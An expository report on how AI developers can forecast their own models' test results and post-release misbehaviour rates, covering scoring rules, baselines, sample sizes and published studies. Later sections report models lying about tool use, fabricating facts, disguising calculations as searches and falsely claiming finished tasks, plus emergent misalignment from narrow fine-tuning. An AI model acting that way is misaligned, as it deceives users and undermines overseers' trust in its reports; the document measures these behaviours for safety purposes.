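The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the team has separated likely results from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall frequency of yes. The better team's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. If that team had said 95% and 5% instead, with the same outcomes, it would have separated the questions equally well but been overconfident, and its score would have been 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825. A developer can use this split to decide what to fix, because an overconfident team can learn to give less extreme probabilities, while a team with low resolution needs to learn more about the model.

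Skill measures how much better a forecast scores than a baseline:

skill = 1 − (team's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has negative skill. Cedar's skill against the outsiders is 1 − 0.254/0.240 = −0.06, so there is no sign in this test that Cedar knows more than the outsiders do. But the test is very small. If the last question had turned out no, Cedar would have scored 0.134 and the outsiders 0.280, giving Cedar a skill of +0.52.

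Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. On a single question where the outsiders said 60%, their squared error is 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. Dividing by the baseline's error therefore magnifies a team's error more when the answer is yes, and a team that also believed 60% would get the best expected skill by saying 77%. This advantage becomes negligible with many independent questions, but subtracting the team's Brier score from the baseline's, instead of dividing, avoids it altogether. The team can't affect the baseline's score, so it gets the best expected result by reporting what it believes.

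Raw scores from different tests are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. A well-calibrated team expects a Brier score of about 0.02 on questions where the true chance is 2%, and 0.25 where it is 50%. A developer that asks itself mostly easy questions will therefore look good. Comparing each team with a baseline on the same questions removes some of this effect. *Evaluating Probabilities* describes a family of asymmetric scoring rules designed to make scores more comparable between situations.

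### Choosing a baseline

The easiest baseline is the previous model's result. It requires no new work if the developer has kept its records and the test hasn't changed, and it is often hard to beat on tests whose results change slowly. A team that beats it has noticed something about how the new model differs. But on a capability that improves with every release, this baseline will nearly always be too low, and a team could beat it just by expecting some improvement.

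A trend line allows for that improvement. The assessor needs results from several earlier models, and should account for the 100% limit on scores. Suppose the last two models scored 60% and 75%. A straight line predicts 90% for the next model and an impossible 105% for the one after. A line through the logarithm of the odds, log(*s*/(100 − *s*)) for a score of *s*, predicts 86% and then 92%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the same transformation in a more elaborate baseline, which fills in a model's missing benchmark scores from its other scores and those of other models. They tested it on 27 models, predicting each model's scores from five of its own and those of models released earlier. The typical error was 4.83 points, though this counts the five revealed scores as errors of zero. An assessor who has shown a team some initial results should compare the team's predictions with a baseline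 that also uses those results.

A team might beat a trend line with general knowledge of AI, so this comparison can't show whether access to the model helped. Chan's control group of outsiders is the best comparison for that purpose. However, recruiting outsiders costs money, and choosing them is difficult because a group that knows little about AI would be too easy to beat.

A language model is a cheaper outsider and can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. When Shan and colleagues used one to make estimates before seeing any answers, it did better than a constant guess of 50%. However, its training data may include published results for the benchmark, which would make it harder to beat on old tests than on new ones. The assessor should record which model made the forecasts, its prompt, and whether it could search the web, so that others can repeat the comparison.

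The assessor should choose the baselines before anyone sees the results, and should avoid using the average of the actual results, because no forecaster could have known it beforehand. Park and colleagues use that average for comparison and describe it as an oracle. On Cedar's questions, a constant forecast equal to the average would have scored 0.24, the same as the outsiders, whose 60% forecast happened to match the real frequency.

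A team with several baselines may beat one by chance and report only that result. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, guards against a similar problem by correcting for all the comparisons between models, including any that a user might prefer to leave out. If the team reports a single score, a comparison with the strongest low-effort baseline is usually the most informative, and for an established test that baseline will often be the trend line. To judge a developer's inside knowledge, the assessor also needs predictions from outsiders.

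### How many questions are enough

Suppose a team really can answer 70% of yes/no questions correctly, and the assessor wants to distinguish it from a team that flips coins. The assessor accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a coin-flipper for a skilled team and wants an 80% chance of recognising the skilled one. The usual approximation for the number of independent questions is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

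which rounds up to 37. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In practice the team passes if it gets at least 24 of the 37 right, which a coin-flipper would do 4.9% of the time.

The number of questions needed falls quickly as the gap between the team's accuracy and the baseline's grows. It takes about 15 questions to distinguish a team that is right 80% of the time from coin-flipping, but about 153 for a team that is right 60% of the time. If the team must instead beat a baseline known to be right 60% of the time, a team that is right 70% of the time needs about 142.

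These figures assume that each question is independent of the others, which is rarely true of evaluations. If a team misjudges how well its model uses a web browser, it may get every question about browsing wrong for the same reason. Miller gives an example from ordinary scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. After allowing for this, Miller found that the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is, was about three times as large as it would be if the questions were independent, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

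For groups of *m* questions whose results have a correlation of *r* within each group, a common approximation is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If a prediction test has 40 questions in eight groups of five, and the correlation within each group is 0.5, it provides about as much information as 13 independent questions. The assessor would need about 111 questions grouped the same way to match 37 independent ones.

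Predictions on different benchmarks provide little independent evidence if the scores are closely related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Where they had complete sets of scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models, and the main one was roughly general capability. A team that correctly guesses that its new model is much better than the last one may therefore be right about 30 benchmarks after making only one good forecast. The assessor can avoid this by asking where the model will do unusually well or badly for its overall level. Unwanted behaviour may follow a different pattern, since most of the scores measured capabilities.

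Comparing the team with the baseline question by question makes better use of a small test. Both tend to do badly on the same surprising results, so taking the difference removes some of that shared variation. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. For Cedar and the outsiders, the average difference is 0.014 with a standard error of about 0.13. Cedar has shown no skill, but five questions are too few to rule it out.

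A small team could therefore save forecasts from several releases and score them together. A test with 20 questions per release will reach a useful size after a few releases, provided that the questions cover different things and the team doesn't change too much. Until then, a low score is a reason to look more closely at the team's reasoning. Chan's suggested responses for a regulator include asking for more extensive evaluations and blocking a release, and the first is easier to justify while the test is still small.

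### When underestimates are more dangerous

A regulator that penalises underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates gives developers the incentive to overestimate that Chan warns about. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much overestimating is optimal. If the penalty per point is three times as large for underestimates as for overestimates, a team minimises its expected penalty by stating the 75th percentile of what it expects, the number it thinks the result has a 75% chance of falling below. In general, if the penalty per point is *a* for underestimates and *b* for overestimates, the best forecast is the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile.

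If a team thinks its model is equally likely to score anywhere from 40 to 60, its middle estimate is 50. But if the penalty is 3 for each point the forecast is too low and 1 for each point it is too high, the team expects a penalty of 10 for predicting 50 and only 7.5 for predicting 55. It will therefore predict 55, and the regulator may wrongly conclude that the team expects a more capable model than it does.

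Chan's first remedy is to grade the reasoning along with the number. A team that predicts 55 would have to explain why, and vague or faulty reasoning would count against it even if the number was right. This directly encourages the team to understand its model, but it requires expert graders, and a team may write a persuasive argument for a number it chose for other reasons. Graders should at least read the reasoning before they know the result, so that a lucky forecast doesn't make a bad argument look good.

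The other remedy is to penalise a team that consistently overestimates across many tests. An honest team that states its middle estimate should be too high about half the time, whereas one that states its 75th percentile will be too high about three-quarters of the time. With the same error risks as before, the regulator would need about 23 independent results to tell them apart, and more if the results are related. If a new training method works less well than expected, even an honest team's forecasts for that release could all be too high, so the regulator should look across several releases.

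The regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by saying exactly what it wants. Gneiting argues that forecasters need to know either how they will be scored or which quantity to state, such as the average or a particular percentile. He simulated a volatile asset price with one forecaster who knew the process that generated it and another who predicted 0.05 every day. Measured by average percentage error, the second forecaster did about 18 times better. Percentage error would also favour low estimates of misbehaviour rates, because an underestimate can be wrong by at most 100%, while an overestimate can be wrong by any amount. A regulator that wants a cautious estimate should ask openly for the 75th percentile, along with the middle estimate, and check that about a quarter of results fall above it.

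For yes/no questions, a regulator can penalise missed dangers more heavily and still reward honesty. Suppose it would take precautions against any danger with at least a 10% chance. It gives a team 9 penalty points for a forecast below 10% if the danger occurs, and 1 point for a forecast of 10% or more if it doesn't. A team that believes the chance is 5% expects 0.45 penalty points if it says 5%, and 0.95 if it says more than 10%. A team that believes the chance is 20% expects 0.8 points if it says 20%, and 1.8 if it says less than 10%. Neither team gains by moving its forecast across the threshold, though a team that believes 5% loses nothing by saying 3%. Gneiting and Raftery explain how to build a strictly proper rule by combining many such thresholds, with more weight on those that matter most to the decision.

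## How well people and language models predict AI results

Whether a skill score of 0.3 is excellent or mediocre depends on how other forecasters score on similar questions. Researchers have measured how well specialists, language models and simple trend lines predict AI results, mostly using public benchmarks and published research rather than a developer's private tests. The people in these studies generally predicted badly, even on work they knew well.

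### Specialists in their own field

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts can predict which of two research ideas will work better. Each question described two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training. The right answer was the method that had won on more of the benchmarks in a published comparison. The experts were 25 language model researchers, five for each of five topics, and 68% of them had published on their topic. On 45 pairs of ideas, the majority vote of each topic's five experts was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

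Individual specialists agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. This is weak evidence that they shared a view of what works, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. Taking only the best specialist on each topic raises the accuracy to 60%, but the researchers picked those specialists using the same 45 questions, so this doesn't show that any of them were good at predicting results. With about nine questions per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average about 69% accuracy.

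The answers were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, and this system got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right. That is only seven more correct answers than the specialists gave, so the comparison is noisy, but the system also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was close to chance even with the same papers. The specialists spent only about nine minutes on each question and had no practice round with feedback, so they might have done better with more time and practice.

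People can also mispredict their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with them. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. Outside economists and machine learning experts who had read a detailed description of the trial were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

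The programmers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points and the outside experts' forecasts by 57 or 58. A team can beat outsiders and still be badly wrong, so an assessor should consider the size of its error as well as its skill. But the trial is weaker evidence about forecasting than 246 tasks might suggest, because all the forecasts depended on how useful the tools were.

The slowdown is out of date. In a later experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI tools cut the time tasks took by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026),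 people using the newer model Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. A programmer who kept predicting a saving of 24% would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and perhaps nearly right a year later, without getting any better at forecasting. An assessor who sees a team's forecasts become more accurate should check whether the team changed its forecasts or the tools' effect changed to match them.

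Feedback may help people forecast better. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR tentatively suspects that its staff were more careful because they knew how wrong people had been in the first trial. Respondents forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027, which METR could check by surveying them again.

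### Results that surprised almost everyone

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this effect, which his team called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the result what they expected, and they didn't predict it. Evans called this a "little survey", so it can't show how rare a correct prediction would have been among safety researchers generally.

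After publication, some people said they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the result, collects several of these reactions and argues that most of these people were misremembering what they had believed. The team's survey is useful because it recorded what people thought before they knew the answer. A developer's staff will probably also say they expected a surprising result if an assessor asks them only afterwards.

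In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well such surprises can be predicted. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour. To imitate a developer forecasting a new model from older ones, they tested forecasters on the five most capable models and kept the other twelve for training.

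Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour rose than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When each model forecast the effect of training on itself, the score was 0.448. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low score may only reflect worse forecasting in general. Still, there was no sign that a model has useful private knowledge of how training will change it.

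A simple statistical formula did much better, at 0.801. It combined four numbers:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages it, as judged by a language model that reads the data
- how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already misbehaved in this way

The formula's Brier score was 0.134. Misbehaviour rose in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.172, and the formula's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.134/0.172 = 0.22. Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the formula did, at 0.785. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the baseline's.

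The formula's weights for the four numbers were fitted to the outcomes of earlier training runs. A developer has records of many such outcomes, so it should be able to build a similar formula for its own models. However, Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and forecasts about open-ended conversations may be less accurate.

### Forecasts of the whole field

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of general AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who also underestimated progress, suggests that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six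 to 18 months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected faster progress than occurred. They helped write AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but the predictions were public and dated.

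Most forecasters in a group are wrong in the same direction. A developer that underestimates all of its new model's scores may therefore have misjudged the pace of the whole field and still know a lot about its own model. Comparing the developer's forecasts with ones outsiders made at the same time removes much of this shared error.

### Language models as forecasters

Park and colleagues had language models read their anonymous test descriptions and forecast the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved. GPT-5's forecasts were off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for results from 2025. Forecasts with errors that large usually can't show whether a new model will beat the last one. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of the same test would produce the higher score, especially when the real gap was large.

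Because GPT-5 might have seen some of these results in training, Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error with web search was 14.1 points, so memory doesn't explain most of its accuracy. On the 23 forecasts where it was more than 50% confident, the error fell to 9.3 points. Seven PhD students who each forecast 20 scores from the same kind of description had an average error of 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points from guessing the average score every time.

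GPT-5's largest errors often came from predicting a score too close to what random guessing would produce, or from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over a task with many steps. Others came from assuming that a generally good model would be good at everything. A developer's staff could check their own forecasts for the same mistakes.

Predicting the effect of a change to a machine learning program is closer to a developer's daily work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose and carry out 288 changes on eight tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores from the idea behind each change, the existing code and the edit. For the 269 changes with usable results, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would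 improve or worsen 82% of the time, and the worst, Kimi K3, 69%. These results are much better than those of the untrained models in Wen and colleagues' study, though the questions were different and the models newer.

The forecasts were less reliable about the size of a change. For Opus 5.5, the actual changes explained 49% of the variation in the predicted ones. All five models underestimated large changes. When a score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of 1.2. Accuracy also differed greatly between tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, the actual changes explained 81% of the variation in predictions on one task and 2% on another. A team that forecasts one kind of test well may forecast another poorly, which is a reason to use several kinds.

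In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasters could predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%, along with its settings, description and code. The 682 runs included curves of loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and of reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good answers. Loss usually falls smoothly, while reward is much noisier.

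Shan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate a named system's accuracy on a benchmark before seeing any of that system's graded answers. The table shows each forecaster's skill against a simple baseline, calculated from the size of the errors instead of Brier scores.

| Quantity to forecast | Forecaster | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score from a description (Park and colleagues) | Seven PhD students | Average score | 0.10 |
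| Benchmark score from a description, 2025 results | GPT-5 | Average score | 0.36 |
| Rest of a loss curve (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Last value seen | 0.66 |
| Rest of a loss curve | Best curve-fitting program | Last value seen | 0.62 |
| Rest of a reward curve | Best language model | Last value seen | 0.43 |
| Rest of a reward curve | Best curve-fitting program | Last value seen | 0.13 |
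| Named system's accuracy, 277 competition cases (Shan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Guess of 50% | 0.15 |
| Named system's accuracy, 400 other cases | Claude Opus 5.5 | Guess of 50% | 0.48 |

Some baselines are harder to beat than others, so a skill of 0.66 on loss curves isn't necessarily more impressive than 0.36 on benchmark scores. Comparisons within a task are more informative. On smooth loss curves, a program with no information about the experiment did nearly as well as the best language model, so a developer that accurately predicts its own loss curve has shown little more than an ability to extend a smooth line. On noisy rewards, the language model did much better than the program, and about a third of its advantage came from reading the experiment's description and code.

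Good average accuracy hid a weakness here too, because no method reliably picked out the training runs that would eventually fail.

Shan and colleagues found that Claude's estimates explained 50% to 89% of the real differences between systems on seven public benchmarks. Nearly all of this accuracy came from knowing the system's name. Given only the name, Claude put 81.7% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 82.0% when it also saw the provider, release date and other details. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, the share of pairs it ordered correctly was only 2 percentage points higher than the share from always ranking the newer system higher, and the difference could be due to chance.

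### Scaling laws and trend lines

Developers have their own method for predicting a model before they train it. A scaling law relates a model's loss to the computing power used in training, typically as

*L* = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the amount of computing, *c* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that the developer estimates from small models. Suppose *c* is 1 and the smallest model has a loss of 3. If models with 10 and 100 times as much computing as the smallest have losses of 2.6 and 2.28, the removable part of the loss falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing. A model with 10,000 times as much computing as the smallest should then have a loss of 1 + 2 × 0.8⁴, or about 1.82.

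The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing, and registered those predictions before training finished. But the report also described an ability that was hard to predict. Earlier models had become worse as they grew on a test of whether a model judges a gamble by its odds rather than its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

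This kind of forecast uses inside information, because outsiders rarely have the small models or know how much computing power a developer used. But it's mostly a forecast of capability. A developer could predict its model's loss to three decimal places without knowing how often the model will deceive its users.

Outsiders can predict a new model's benchmark scores by fitting trends to public scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this. They fitted each one to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models in total. For the leading models, predicting a benchmark score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. The error fell to 8.2 points when they used a straight line to predict a model's general capability from its release date, then an S-shaped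 curve to predict its benchmark score from that capability.

They used a similar method to forecast results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. For January 2026 they predicted 54% for models with a simple set of tools and 87% for the best-prepared systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6 points below the higher forecast. That forecast was fairly accurate for a trend line drawn almost a year earlier, and a developer would need to be more accurate to show special knowledge of its model.

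Predictions improve further with more information about the particular model. If the developer has already seen some of its new model's results, an assessor should expect an error closer to 5 points than to 15, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos achieved an error of about 5.

### When nobody predicts well

Questions like those Wen and colleagues asked could give every developer the same low score, as Chan feared. Suppose one developer answers such questions correctly 60% of the time and another 55%. With the same error risks as in the earlier calculations, an assessor would need about 1,200 independent questions for each developer to tell which is better, which is more than any developer is likely to answer.

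An assessor should run a small trial first and drop any kind of question on which nobody beats the baseline. Questions about direction may be more useful than questions about exact size, since Bansal and colleagues' models were much better at predicting direction.

Outside experts' poor results may not carry over to developers, who have more information about their own models. Wen and colleagues' specialists judged other people's ideas from short summaries, and Park and colleagues' students had no access to the models. A developer has months of logs and the results of similar training runs. When Zhao and colleagues showed language models some related runs, the models' error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%. In another experiment, they changed the training code partway through. Two leading models used a description of the change to put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order, while assuming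 that the run in the lead would stay ahead was right only 46% of the time. These results give good reason to expect that developers can predict better than outsiders, but someone would have to test this for each kind of question.

### When an outside model predicts as well as the developer

A developer that predicts no better than an outside language model has shown no inside knowledge, even if both are accurate. Language models are now hard to beat at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a summer 2026 tournament on general forecasting questions in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, well within chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the best ten, so an assessor should use a few strong models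 instead of averaging every model available.

A developer that only matches the outside model may still have inside knowledge, because the test may have asked only about things that anyone could work out from public information. Shan and colleagues found that, on four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. An assessor looking for inside knowledge could therefore ask the developer which kinds of question its model will get wrong, as well as what its overall score will be.

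The outside model should also have a fair chance without being able to look up the answers. When Park and colleagues first let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, it could identify about 70% of the papers containing the results. New tests avoid this problem. But an outside model knows less about an unreleased system than about a famous one, which makes its predictions easier to beat. So the assessor should give it the previous model's scores and anything else the developer has published.

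A developer may know something useful even if its forecasts are slightly less accurate overall than an outside model's. Suppose the outside model's average squared error is 25, the developer's is 36, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two forecasts would give an expected squared error of (25 + 36)/4, or about 15, so the developer's forecasts add information. Averaging can also help just by cancelling random noise, so the assessor should check that adding the developer's forecasts helps more than adding those of a second outside model.

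None of these studies compares AI developers with one another. Becker and colleagues' experts included staff from leading AI companies, but the published averages combine them with academics, and Todd compares company leaders as a group with other groups. So nobody knows how much developers differ in how well they predict their own models, or what a typical score would be. For a first answer, several developers could forecast their own models' results on the same new tests, and one outside language model could forecast all the results for comparison.

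## Forecasting how often a released model will misbehave

Most people care more about how often a model will misbehave when they use it than about its test scores. A developer can forecast this rate too, then check the forecast against its logs a few weeks after release. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often the new replies are bad. Williams and colleagues published the forecasts for GPT-5.4 alongside the real rates and the previous model's rates, so anyone can compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of assuming the rates wouldn't change.

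### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages to Y, keep each message and the conversation before it, and delete the rest. X then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to their list of categories. For each category, they write and then freeze instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply belongs in that category. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that the grader flags.

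After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of X's real replies. The researchers check whether X misbehaves in any way their list left out, whether each known behaviour became more or less common, as they had forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered content the model shouldn't produce, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the grader also read the model's private reasoning, because the reply alone often doesn't show whether the model knew it was misleading the user.

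The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it misses anything that develops over several turns with the new model. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. They used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are about ordinary chat.

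Real rates for GPT-5.4 ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Being wrong by 5 per 100,000 hardly matters for the commonest behaviour, but it matters a lot for the rarest. The researchers therefore mostly report the multiplicative error:

error = the larger of (forecast / real rate) and (real rate / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A forecast of 10 has an error of 1.5 if the real rate is either 15 or 6.67. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

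### Direction and size

The simplest useful forecast for a release decision is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine categories of forbidden content, giving 27 cases over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13, and the usual tests in 7.

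Extremism accounts for part of that gap. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change in all three cases. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9. The simulation's clearest advantage is therefore that it can still predict a change when models no longer fail the difficult prompts. For two of the three releases, the researchers ran the simulation after the model was already public.

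Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as 1.5. But a forecaster who knows only that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others will also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

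The two methods differ much more on individual categories. In the table, all rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of forecast | Error of "same as GPT-5.2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
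| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method's best forecast was for lying about tools. The rate of lying tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

The forecast was worst for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The real rate also tripled, but the simulated rate was well below GPT-5.2's. Chance can't explain the error. In 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would produce three or four cases, while the real rate would produce about 70. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

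Multiplicative error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. For GPT-5.4, the nine largest errors were all underestimates, a pattern that should worry a safety team.

### Testing the forecasts against a simple baseline

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. They tested it with a version of the logarithmic score, because multiplicative error is poorly suited to statistical testing. For each of the 20 categories, they subtracted the score for the previous model's rates from the simulation's score. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. They therefore tried every combination of plus and minus signs for the differences, about a million in all. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the actual average did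 (*p* = 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but three common or badly forecast behaviours determined the average. It gained a lot on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost roughly half as much again on calculator hacking. The score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones, so forecasting fabricated facts 2.5 times too low worsened it about 40 times as much as forecasting extremism 3.5 times too low. A team most worried about rare, serious harm would therefore want the errors for each category as well as the average.

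OpenAI argues that the categories that matter most are those whose rates change a lot. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in 8. Among the 9 that changed less, it had the smaller error in 3. This suggests that the simulation can detect large changes, but the comparison favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category selected for changing that much. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

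A fairer way to use both methods would be to choose a rule beforehand. For example, a team could use the last model's rate unless the simulation shows a change of more than 1.5, in which case it would use the simulation's rate. On the GPT-5.4 figures, this rule would have improved the forecast for lying about tools and worsened the one for calculator hacking. The team would need several releases to find out whether the rule helps on balance.

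### What OpenAI registered, and when

A forecast is more credible if its author couldn't have known the outcome. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts and scoring rules with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts without changing the categories, hypotheses or tests. The published forecasts are the April ones, made more than six weeks after release but before the researchers first looked at the real rates on 21 April. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention that they were made after release.

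After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the forecasts based on difficult prompts, and correcting this made that baseline stronger. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" baseline look much worse than it was. The table shows how the corrections changed the results. A low *p* is evidence that the simulation did better.

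| Forecasts | *p* against last model's rates | *p* against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying mistake alone accounts for essentially all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66. Williams and colleagues disclosed it although it weakened their case, and they say nobody should treat 0.047 as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected that baseline after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either baseline. Outsiders can work this out only because the team filed its first attempt publicly and reported all three stages.

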